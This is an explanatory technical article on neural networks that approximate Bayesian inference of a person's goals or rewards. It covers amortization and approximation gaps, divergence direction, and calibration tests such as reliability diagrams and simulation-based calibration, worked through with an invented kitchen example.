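# The amortization gap and the calibration of learned goal and reward inference

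## What does a network that infers someone's goal try to compute?

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. It is part of the wider ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, which psychologists call "theory of mind". The same task arises in artificial intelligence whenever a machine has to help a person who hasn't said explicitly what they want.

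The usual mathematical treatment is Bayesian. An observer starts with some idea of which goals are likely and how a person with each goal would behave, and combines the two into a probability for each goal. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, still describes this as the mainstream way to model uncertainty about other minds. But the full calculation can take minutes or hours, and an assistant helping in a kitchen has a second or two to respond. So researchers also train neural networks to reproduce the probabilities that the full calculation would give, using a few observed actions and one fast pass.

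### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the version that much later work builds on. Planning runs from a goal to actions. Inverse planning runs from observed actions back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of each goal before the person has moved. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act as observed. The left-hand side is the posterior, and ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to add up to one. The "exact posterior" is the set of probabilities that this rule gives for a stated prior and a stated model of behaviour. Only the arithmetic is exact, so an unrealistic model of behaviour will still produce unreasonable probabilities.

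The likelihood is where the model of behaviour comes in. If the observer assumed that people always take the best available action, a single clumsy step would rule out the person's true goal for good. The common fix is to assume that people usually take good actions and sometimes take worse ones:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of action) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action measures how well it serves the goal, including what the person would do afterwards. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, an action had a higher value the less walking it left. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best one. Someone who behaves like this is called "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose formula for the energies of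 particles has the same form. Researchers still commonly use this model. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, replaces the value with the cost of the remaining plan, and infers the person's beliefs along with the goal.

In an invented example, a person who wants tea, coffee or soup walks towards a kitchen cupboard. The observer starts with no reason to favour any of the three, so each has a prior of one third. The observer treats the walk as a single choice between this cupboard and the rest of the kitchen, with β at 1. Heading for the cupboard is worth 0.41 more than heading elsewhere to someone who wants tea, 0.85 less to someone who wants coffee, and 2.20 less to someone who wants soup. The formula then gives likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the exact posterior is 0.60 for tea, 0.30 for coffee and 0.10 for soup.

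Reward inference is the same problem with a continuous unknown. The observer infers a list of real numbers, one for how much the person values each possible state of the world, rather than choosing among three named goals. This is also known as inverse reinforcement learning, and Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the Bayesian form, with a prior over reward functions, a Boltzmann-type likelihood and a posterior. They wanted a whole distribution because behaviour rarely determines a single reward function. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since a person who cares about nothing has no reason to do one thing over another.

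### Paying for the planning once

The hard part of the kitchen calculation is finding the value of each step. To know how well a step serves the goal of making soup, the observer has to work out how a person would go about making soup from there, which is a planning problem. The observer has to solve one such problem for every candidate goal or, when inferring rewards, for every candidate reward function, and Ramachandran and Amir's method considers a long sequence of reward functions. Arora and Doshi find that solving these planning problems takes up most of the running time of such methods, and that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary.

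*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) timed a baseline that computes a Boltzmann-rational policy for every goal and then applies Bayes' rule. In a maze with doors, keys and three gems to choose from, the baseline spent 3,326 seconds on planning before it could process the first action. In a computer security problem with 20 possible goals, it spent 18,038 seconds, about five hours. Planning had still not converged in either problem, and the posteriors were flat, giving each goal a probability of one in three in the maze and one in twenty in the security problem. Once planning was over, applying Bayes' rule to each new observation took only 0.12 seconds in the maze and 0.75 seconds in the security problem.

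There are ways to reduce the computation without a trained network. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm plans only as far ahead as the observations require, and it needed 3.3 seconds to start in the maze and 375 seconds in the security problem. It still has to plan again for each new person. All of these figures come from problems where someone can write down the list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) deals with settings where the list is very long or endless, which is closer to the range of goals a person in a real kitchen might have.

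Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call standard inference algorithms "memoryless" because they repeat all their work when given the same question twice. Amortized inference reuses earlier work. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large initial cost over many years of use. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe doing computation upfront so that later answers are fast. In the modern version, the upfront computation trains a neural network, here called an inference network or encoder.

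Training works roughly as follows. A program draws a goal from the prior, simulates a person who pursues it according to the assumed model of behaviour, and records the person's first few steps. The network takes these steps as input and outputs a probability for each goal. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the drawn goal. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce this penalty, then repeats the process with many thousands of simulated people.

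This training leads to Bayes' rule even though nobody shows the network a posterior. Of the simulated people who walk to the cupboard in the way described above, 60% want tea, 30% want coffee and 10% want soup. A network that sees only the walk can't tell them apart, so the output with the lowest average penalty across the group is exactly (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). This holds because the logarithmic penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that the true probabilities are the unique best output. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) use that property in *BayesFlow 2*, a software library for this kind of training, to build a general recipe that needs only a simulator. Where exact posteriors can be computed during training, a designer can also use them directly as targets, as Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) did in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter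 Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*.

A recent system shows what the finished product looks like. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, trained an agent that watches a single demonstration, infers the demonstrator's goal with no further training, and then pursues that goal itself. The posterior that its inference network approximates is

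P(goal | demonstration) ∝ P(goal) × exp(total reward for that goal − log Z)

The term Z reflects how much reward a typical path would collect for the same goal. Without it, the observer would overrate goals that almost any behaviour would serve. Computing Z requires summing over every path the demonstrator could have taken, separately for each goal, so Wantlin and colleagues fitted a network instead.

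### Two answers that both say tea

In the kitchen example, suppose a trained inference network takes the person's walk to the cupboard as input and outputs 0.90 for tea, 0.08 for coffee and 0.02 for soup.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the observed steps | Exact posterior | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Coffee | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Soup | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

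Tea is the most probable goal in both columns, so a test that only counted how often the top guess was right would score them the same. But after one observation, the network gives tea about the probability that exact inference would give it after three separate, equally informative observations (0.89). The network's posterior is overconfident, meaning more concentrated than the evidence warrants.

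Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that of all the goals given 70%, 70% turn out to be the true one. The exact posterior is calibrated on average whenever the prior and the model of behaviour are right. If the network gives 90% to tea every time someone makes this walk, but only 60% of those people want tea, it is badly calibrated for that walk. One person choosing coffee would not reveal the problem, so testing for it takes many cases.

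This matters when an assistant has to act rather than just name one goal, because the right action often depends on the second and third most likely goals. Suppose tea and coffee both need the kettle and soup doesn't. Filling the kettle is then useful with probability 0.90 under the exact posterior and 0.98 under the network's, so it looks sensible either way. Dropping a teabag into the mug is a mistake with probability 0.40 under the exact posterior but 0.10 under the network's. The assistant needs that probability to decide whether to ask first, and can't get it from the best guess alone.

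Ramachandran and Amir proved a version of this for rewards. If an agent has to commit to a policy now, the policy that loses least on average is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean, which averages all the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability. They also warn that the most probable reward function can represent the posterior poorly when the posterior has several peaks, as it typically does. So even an agent that can't ask anyone needs more than the most probable reward function. Later sections compute the loss caused by the difference between the two columns.

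### Three things that can be wrong

When an assistant makes tea for someone who wanted soup, the network may not be to blame.

An observer may be unsure of someone's goal simply because there is too little evidence. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a figure moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. While the figure was going round an obstacle, on a path that was about equally short for two of the goals, viewers gave those two similar probabilities. One step past the obstacle made the goal clear, and viewers could not have worked it out sooner, however well they reasoned. Baker and colleagues also describe a cook sent to fetch two eggs, who might be helping with a frittata or a soufflé. This kind of uncertainty belongs in the posterior, and only making more observations or asking a question can remove it.

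Exact inference can also give wrong answers when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, a problem called misspecification. In the invented kitchen, suppose the observer sets β to 2 when the person's true value is 1, and so assumes they are more deliberate than they are. The same walk then gives an exact posterior of (0.81, 0.18, 0.01), which is calculated correctly but is nearly as overconfident as the network's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found a subtler case. A simulated agent in their maze picked up one key, then turned back for another that it should have fetched earlier. Human observers revised their view of which gem it was after, but the Boltzmann-rational baseline continued to favour the old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the noise model, which treats undoing one's own steps as a fairly likely slip, whereas people read it as a sign that the plan was poor. Across ten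 runs, six of which followed a roundabout or failed plan, the baseline's probabilities correlated at 0.51 with the average human judgement, against 0.89 for an algorithm that models imperfect planning. There were only eight human judges, and agreeing with them is not the same as being right, but a faster or better-trained network would not have closed that difference.

The remaining error comes from the network's own approximation. Only this error is an inference gap, which is the distance between the network's output and the exact posterior for the same prior, model of behaviour and observations. It has parts that call for different remedies. The 0.90 in the table is an inference gap by construction, because everything else is the same in the other column.

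Dubey and colleagues' results separate the amortization gap from misspecification and ambiguity. They inferred whether a simulated planner looks one, two or three steps ahead from its choices in a tree of hidden rewards. Planning depth is a trait rather than a goal, but the inference method is the same, including the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. The simulated planners followed the assumed model, so misspecification can't have played a part. In the shallowest tree, all three kinds of planner behave alike, and the exact posterior gave the true depth an average probability of 0.333, no better than the prior. The network gave it 0.332, which is about as well as any method could do with such ambiguous behaviour. In the deepest tree, the choices contained much more information about depth, but the network failed to extract much of it. The exact posterior gave the true depth 0.636 on average and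 the network only 0.403, although its training had included exact posteriors as targets.

Its error also seems to be underconfidence, the opposite of the error in the kitchen example, so an inference gap can make an assistant too hesitant as well as too sure. When Dubey and colleagues had the network infer working-memory capacity as well, its posteriors moved less from the prior than the exact posteriors did, especially in the trees where there was most to learn.

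In practice, the sources of error are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because a wrong model of behaviour can also widen the inference gap. Kühmichel and colleagues contrast these networks with classical sampling algorithms. A converged sampler returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model fits the real person. A network given behaviour unlike any in its training can drift away from that posterior, and its output may then match no coherent Bayesian calculation. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) tested this on a simple statistical problem with a known exact answer, estimating two averages from 100 data points. The network's error generally grew as the data departed further from the model used in training.

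## Why does the network's answer differ from the exact one?

The kitchen network gives tea a probability of 0.90 where Bayes' rule gives 0.60. One possible reason is that the network can only output distributions of a certain shape, and the exact posterior has a different shape. Another is that the network can output the exact posterior, but its weights, which have to work for every person it observes, produce a different distribution for this walk. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) separates these errors, calling the first the approximation gap and the second the amortization gap.

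A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns to generate images. Its decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image, and its encoder works backwards from an image to a probability distribution over the hidden numbers that could have produced it. A goal-inference network does the same job as the encoder, but it infers a goal from behaviour instead of hidden numbers from an image.

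### Splitting the gap

Write x for the observed behaviour, z for the goal, p(z | x) for the exact posterior and q(z | x) for the network's output. The usual measure of how far apart the two are is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q, p) = average under q of log [q(z | x) ÷ p(z | x)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In most problems nobody can compute it directly, because it contains the exact posterior. The way round this starts from p(x) = p(x, z) ÷ p(z | x), which holds for every goal z. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z | x), and averaging over goals drawn from q gives

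log p(x) = average under q of log [p(x, z) ÷ q(z | x)] + KL(q, p)

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), written L[q]. We can compute it using p(x, z), the prior times the likelihood, without knowing the posterior. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), and the gap between them is exactly the divergence. Raising the ELBO with the model fixed therefore brings q closer to the exact posterior.

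In the kitchen, the prior times the likelihood is 0.200 for tea, 0.100 for coffee and 0.033 for soup. These add up to 1/3, the probability of the walk, so log p(x) is −1.099. The ELBO of the network's output is −1.326. The difference of 0.227 nats is the inference gap.

Now let q* be the best distribution for this one case among all those the network is able to output. Then

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

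or, written with divergences,

KL(q, p) = KL(q*, p) + [KL(q, p) − KL(q*, p)]

In both lines, the first term on the right is the approximation gap, which would remain even if someone had unlimited time to fit a distribution to this one case. The other term is the amortization gap, the extra error from using one network for every case.

### The original measurements

To measure the split, Cremer and colleagues needed q* for individual images. They started from the prior, not the encoder's answer, and adjusted a separate mean and variance for each hidden number until the ELBO stopped improving. The outputs were factorized Gaussians, meaning one bell curve per hidden number and no correlations between the numbers. They estimated log p(x) with slow sampling methods.

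| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Amortization gap with a larger encoder (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| CIFAR-10, binarized (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | – |

The amortization gap grew faster than the approximation gap as the images got harder, and for photographs it made up over 70% of the total gap. The gaps are averages over 1,000 training images for digits and clothing, but only 100 for photographs. The per-image fitting may have stopped short of the optimum, which would make the real amortization gaps larger than those measured.

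Cremer and colleagues also froze a digit decoder, so that the exact posteriors couldn't change, and trained weak encoders with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91. A more flexible output distribution cut the amortization gap to about 13 nats, while the approximation gap fell by less than 1.5. The extra parameters mostly helped the weak encoder find good answers, although people usually add them to widen the range of answers it can give.

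The small approximation gaps in the table are a poor guide to how well a factorized Gaussian would fit a posterior over someone's rewards. An autoencoder's decoder is trained together with its encoder, which pushes it towards posteriors that the encoder can represent. When Cremer and colleagues trained a digit model whose encoder used a flexible output distribution and then fitted factorized Gaussians to its posteriors, the best fits were 24.6 nats off, compared with 1.43 in the model that had used factorized Gaussians from the start. A designer who infers goals fixes the model of behaviour in advance, so that model doesn't adapt to the encoder during training.

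Between 2018 and 2026, researchers mostly kept the split and looked for causes of the error. They have traced it to the training objective, missing inputs, the way a network summarizes its observations, memorized training cases, and cases that training rarely covers.

### A list of goals leaves only the amortization gap

A network that chooses among a finite list of goals normally ends in a softmax, which turns one score per goal into positive probabilities that add up to one. If the scores equal the logarithms of the exact probabilities, the output is the exact posterior. This works whenever every goal has a positive probability, which is always true under the Boltzmann-rational model. The approximation gap is therefore zero, and the entire 0.227 nats in the kitchen example is amortization gap.

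A finite list also makes the gap easier to measure. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) note in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that one can typically find the posterior over a discrete unknown by enumeration if it has few enough possible values. Enumerating goals is slow, but it gives the exact reference that Cremer and colleagues could only estimate. Dubey and colleagues had such a reference for their three planning depths. Their network fell short of exact inference, and the shape of its output can't explain why.

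The approximation gap can return when the listed goals are combinations. Suppose someone is equally likely to want tea with a biscuit or soup with bread, and the network has one output for tea or soup and a separate, independent output for biscuit or bread. However long it trains, the best it can do is give each item a probability of 0.5, which puts a quarter of the probability on tea with bread and another quarter on soup with a biscuit.

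Entropy, the average of −log probability, measures how spread out a distribution is. Before the walk to the cupboard, the three goals are equally likely and the entropy is 1.099 nats. After it, the exact posterior has an entropy of 0.898 nats and the network's output has 0.375. The walk should therefore reduce uncertainty by 0.20 nats, but the network reduces it by 0.72.

### Two directions of divergence

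The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the kitchen example, KL(network, exact) is 0.227 nats, but KL(exact, network), which averages over the exact posterior, is 0.314. The second order gives a much larger penalty when the network assigns almost no probability to a goal the person may have. If the network's probability for soup fell from 0.02 to 0.002 and its probability for tea rose by the same amount, KL(exact, network) would rise from 0.314 to 0.533, while KL(network, exact) would rise only from 0.227 to 0.277.

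The training on simulated people described earlier minimizes KL(exact, network). This is possible because drawing a goal and then simulating the behaviour gives pairs in the same proportions as taking the behaviour first and drawing a goal from its exact posterior, as Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) set out in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*. The only term in the KL that depends on the network is the average of −log q, called the cross-entropy.

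For the kitchen walk, the cross-entropy is 1.212 nats. The entropy of the exact posterior, which is the lowest cross-entropy any network can reach, accounts for 0.898, and KL(exact, network) accounts for the other 0.314. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for networks that make Bayesian predictions, the average cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value by the average KL(exact, network). Cross-entropy training therefore recovers the exact posterior given unlimited simulated people, a flexible enough network and an optimizer that finds the best weights.

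Maximizing the ELBO minimizes KL(network, exact) instead. As Mittal and colleagues note, this objective can use observations from any source, so an assistant's designer could train on recordings of real people whose goals nobody knows. But every training step has to evaluate the likelihood of the goals the network proposes, which in goal inference means planning. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that KL(exact, network) is practical when one can sample from the target, and KL(network, exact) when one can evaluate it.

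With a softmax and unlimited capacity, both objectives lead to the exact posterior. They give different answers when the family of outputs is too narrow to include it. Suppose an assistant infers how much someone values sugar, where zero means indifference. Given the evidence, the exact posterior is an equal mix of two bell curves, one around +2 (strong liking) and one around −2 (strong dislike), each with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the network can output only one bell curve.

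| Output | KL(exact, network) | KL(network, exact) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve: mean 0, standard deviation 2.06 | 0.72 nats | 2.1 nats |
| Narrow curve: mean +2, standard deviation 0.5 | 15 nats | 0.69 nats |

Cross-entropy training produces the wide curve, which covers both possibilities but peaks at indifference, even though hardly anybody is indifferent. ELBO training produces a narrow curve on one peak and leaves out the other half of the posterior. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) analyses a case of this kind and finds that the wide curve is typically not a local optimum for KL(network, exact), so ELBO training that started there would tend to move towards one peak.

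An assistant that has to know when to ask is better off with a posterior that is too wide than with one that is too narrow. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) likewise treats the overly wide posteriors that usually come from KL(exact, network) as more desirable, but they can predict badly. Mittal and colleagues had networks infer the centres of two clusters of points and measured their squared prediction error, which was 5.00 for random guessing. When the output was a single Gaussian, a transformer trained on KL(exact, network) scored 2.50 and one trained on KL(network, exact) scored 0.49. The gap probably arises because swapping the two centres leaves the data unchanged, so the posterior has two equally good peaks, and anything halfway between them fits poorly. With a more flexible output, the scores were 0.62 and 0.47.

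### When the network sees only part of the history

An assistant may arrive in the kitchen late, or its designer may feed it only the most recent steps to save time. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, showed that ELBO training then goes wrong even with a perfect network and an unrestricted family of outputs. All histories that look the same to the network have to share one output, but the ELBO compares that output with the exact posterior for each complete history. The best compromise is

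q(z) ∝ exp(average over the unseen part of log p(z | complete history))

The network's answer is a geometric mean of the possible posteriors, whereas the correct answer for an observer with partial information is their ordinary average. The difference matters because a single history that nearly excludes a goal can pull that goal's geometric mean close to zero.

In the kitchen, suppose half of the people who walk to the cupboard took milk from the fridge earlier, while the assistant wasn't there.

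| | Tea | Coffee | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior if the person took milk | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Exact posterior if the person took no milk | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary average: correct without seeing the fridge | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled geometric mean: best output under the ELBO | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Coffee and soup both get little probability because each is very unlikely under one of the two histories. The output is therefore overconfident about tea, and neither more training nor a larger network would help. Bayer and colleagues call this loss the conditioning gap.

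In their simplest example, an observer who has seen nothing should have a variance of 1, and an observer who has seen the data a variance of 0.1. The best output under the ELBO for a network that has seen nothing also has a variance of 0.1. (The paper prints an even smaller value, 1/91, but that doesn't follow from the noise level it states.)

The conditioning gap disappears if the unseen part adds no information about the unknown, for example when the visible steps already determine the goal. In other cases it can be large. When Bayer and colleagues presented handwritten digits one row at a time, a model whose encoder received only the rows so far reached an ELBO of −98.99 nats, compared with −88.45 when the encoder received the whole image. The difference was smaller for traffic speeds near Seattle (−2.97 compared with −2.78), and an encoder given only a short look ahead at the start did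 as well as one given the full record.

Cross-entropy training on the visible steps avoids the problem. The penalty, averaged over the unseen visits to the fridge, depends only on the ordinary average of the posteriors, so it is lowest at the correct answer, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). This is a good reason to prefer cross-entropy training for an assistant that has to guess before the person has finished.

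### When sharing a network costs nothing

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, asked when a shared network can match the best distribution fitted to each case separately. This requires that cases with the same input have the same best answer, and that the network be flexible enough to represent the function from input to best answer.

They proved that such a function exists for what they call simple hierarchical models, in which each case has its own hidden variable and each observation depends only on that variable and on quantities common to all cases. They considered only models that treat all cases alike, and among these no other structure guarantees such a function. The kitchen qualifies if every visitor has one goal and the network receives everything that visitor did. The network can also be small. In one nonlinear problem, a network with two hidden layers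 of four units each matched 10,000 separately fitted distributions, although some runs failed to converge from an unlucky starting point.

The network's input matters more than its size. In a time series where each hidden value depended on the previous observation, a network that received only the current observation could not close the amortization gap even with 20 units per layer, while one that also received the previous observation closed it with four. For hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step, Margossian and Blei proved that sometimes no function of only part of the data can close the gap. A person's goal can be such a state, as when someone starts making tea and switches to soup. An assistant that infers the current goal from a fixed window of recent steps may therefore have an amortization gap that no larger network can close.

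A network can also lose information while processing its input. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that encode each observation separately and then average the codes. The average leaves out information that the network needs to get the variance right, and the resulting part of the amortization gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Averaging products of the features as well improves this to 1/n². In experiments, the gap shrank as n^−0.81 and n^−1.75, respectively. With either method, the gap is largest when there are few observations, as for an assistant that has watched only two or three steps. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) offers a diagnostic that distinguishes a bad summary of the data from a bad inference based on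 a good summary.

### Memorized cases and rare ones

The larger encoders in Cremer and colleagues' table did better on training images, but larger encoders can do worse on new ones. When Cremer and colleagues trained on 50,000 clothing images, the approximation gap was about the same for training and new images, but the encoder overfitted. By the end of training, a larger encoder gave clearly worse inferences on new images than a smaller one with a more flexible output. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) measured an inference gap of 8.54 nats on new handwritten digits. Forcing the encoder to respond more smoothly to its input reduced the gap to 6.34. The same constraint helped on silhouettes but not on characters from many alphabets, so overfitting isn't always the main problem.

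Under cross-entropy training, memorization makes a network overconfident. Suppose the training data are recordings of ten people walking to the cupboard, each with a slightly different stride that has nothing to do with their goal. A large network can learn which stride went with which goal and give each person's goal a probability near 1. Its penalty on those ten people then falls towards zero, far below the 0.898 nats that even the exact posterior would average on new people. When an eleventh person walks in, the network is likely to be just as confident without good reason. A simulator that produces new people at every step prevents this, but recordings of real people are limited.

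Some error remains even with unlimited simulation. Hülskamp and colleagues trained networks on simulated tables alone to predict a missing label in a table from the labeled rows. The error due to limited training data fell roughly in proportion to the number of tables, as theory predicts. But networks that differed only in their random seeds and training tables still gave different predictions. In one design, two networks predicted different labels for 9.1% of test rows after about 10,000 training tables, and further training reduced this only to 7.6%. In a similar comparison, making the networks six times larger reduced the share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

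To locate the error, Hülskamp and colleagues compared the networks with a reference built from 24 long sampling runs per table. The average divergence was small but very unevenly spread. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the total with 64 labelled rows, and for over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. They think the persistent errors fall on inputs that are rare in training, and the arithmetic of the penalty supports this. If one simulated person in a thousand makes the walk to the cupboard, the kitchen network's error of 0.314 nats adds only about 0.0003 to its average penalty, so correcting the error would barely lower the average that training minimizes.

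## How can one test whether the stated uncertainty is right?

Comparing the network's output with the exact posterior would show whether the stated uncertainty is right, but in most problems computing that posterior takes too much computation. Designers usually have a simulator, though, and every simulated person has a known goal or reward. Most tests therefore run the network on many simulated people and check whether the probabilities it gives match how often its claims about their goals or rewards are true. Because these tests don't use the exact posterior, a network can pass them even when its output is far from that posterior.

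### Scoring a short list of goals

The simplest check is a reliability diagram. The designer runs the network on a few thousand simulated people and sorts the cases into bins by the probability the network gave to its top goal, such as 0.5 to 0.6. For each bin, the designer plots the average stated probability against the share of cases in which the top goal was the true one. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise, and an overconfident network's points lie below it. The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number:

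ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share correct − average stated probability|

Suppose 100 people make the walk to the cupboard, the network gives tea a probability of 0.90 every time, and 60 of them want tea. The diagram then has a single point at (0.90, 0.60), and the calibration error is 0.30. The standard error of a share measured on 100 cases is about 0.05, so this error is too large to be due to chance. Smaller errors take more data to detect. If a network outputs 0.90 and is right 85% of the time, that bin needs about 200 cases before the difference reaches two standard errors. Even a perfectly calibrated network will show a calibration error slightly above zero, because the measure uses absolute values, which keep chance deviations in different bins from canceling.

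A diagram for the top goal also does not check the probabilities of the other goals. The kitchen network gives coffee a probability of 0.08, but 30 of the 100 people want coffee. An assistant that uses the probability of the second most likely goal needs a separate diagram for each goal.

Scoring rules look at the whole output. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true goal, which is also the penalty used in training. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, adds up the squared differences between the output and the truth, where the true goal counts as 1 and the others as 0. If the person wants tea, the kitchen network's Brier score is 0.10² + 0.08² + 0.02² = 0.017. If the person wants coffee, it is 0.90² + 0.92² + 0.02² = 1.657. Lower is better for both scores, and these are the averages over people who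 make the walk:

| Output for the walk | Stated minus actual share for tea | Log score (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0 | 0.898 | 0.540 |
| Network (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | +0.30 | 1.212 | 0.685 |
| Prior (1/3 each) | −0.27 | 1.099 | 0.667 |

Part of each score is unavoidable, because the walk is ambiguous. The rest of the network's log score is the KL(exact, network) computed earlier, and the rest of its Brier score is 0.145, the sum of the squared differences between its output and the exact posterior. On both scores, the network does worse than the prior, which ignores the walk.

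The log score penalizes near-certain mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. In the earlier variant where the network gives soup a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.02, its log score for a person who wants soup rises from 3.9 to 6.2 nats, while its Brier score rises only from 1.78 to 1.85. The log score is therefore the better choice when the main worry is that the network will rule out a goal someone has.

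### Ranks and coverage for continuous rewards

When the unknown is a continuous reward weight, such as how much someone values sugar, no two cases have the same true value and there is nothing to count in the same way. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use ranks instead. Applied to reward inference, their procedure goes as follows:

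1. Draw a reward weight from the prior.
2. Simulate the behaviour of a person with that weight.
3. Give the behaviour to the network and draw, say, 99 samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many samples lie below the true weight. This rank is a number from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat for thousands of simulated people and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network outputs the exact posterior, the histogram is flat. The true weight and the 99 samples are then all draws from the same distribution given the behaviour, so the true weight is equally likely to land in any position among them.

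Suppose the exact posterior for sugar is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the network gets the centre right but outputs a standard deviation of 0.5. Its samples are too close together, so the true weight often falls above or below most of them. The lowest and highest tenths of the ranks then each contain 26% of the cases instead of 10%, while the two middle tenths contain only 5% each. This U-shaped histogram indicates overconfidence. A posterior that is too wide gives a hump in the middle, and one that is systematically too low gives a slope, with too many high ranks. When there are several reward weights to infer, each needs its own histogram.

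The original method didn't work for discrete unknowns such as goals, where samples often tie with the true value. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that breaking the ties at random makes the ranks uniform again.

Coverage is a closely related check. For each simulated person, one finds the smallest region that holds, say, 90% of the network's posterior and records whether the true value is inside. The expected coverage is the share of cases in which the true value is inside, and it should be 90%. In the sugar example it is only 59%. The check also works when the unknown is one of a list of options. The kitchen network's 90% region contains only tea, which is correct for 60% of the people who make the walk. The exact posterior's 90% region contains tea and coffee, which covers 90% of them. For continuous unknowns, *Calibrating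 Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) defines a calibration error as the absolute difference between the nominal level (90% in these examples) and the coverage, averaged over many levels.

### How often networks fail

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran large-scale coverage tests on seven problems, including a queue, an epidemic on a grid, predators and prey, and the masses of two colliding black holes. They trained five networks at each training size, from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, and measured coverage at levels from 5% to 95% on at least 5,000 new simulations. Their methods included neural posterior estimation, which is the cross-entropy training described earlier, and neural ratio estimation, in which a classifier learns how much a parameter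 value raises the probability of the data. They also tested methods that fit one observation at a time, repeating each on 300 observations.

Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Small training sets made the overconfidence worse, and large ones didn't always eliminate it. Misspecification can't explain the result, because the test data came from the same simulators as the training data.

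However, the amortized networks tended to be less overconfident than the methods that fit one observation at a time, so amortization in particular is not to blame. They were also far easier to check. Testing an amortized network on 100,000 cases took a few hours to a few days, while testing the other methods on 300 cases took months. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, although some of the averages were still overconfident.

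Hermans and colleagues prefer posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, because wrongly excluding the true value misdirects a scientist's research, which is much worse than failing to exclude a false value. Delaunoy's (2024) thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, is based on this preference. It applies only partly to the kitchen, since an assistant with very wide posteriors would keep asking questions.

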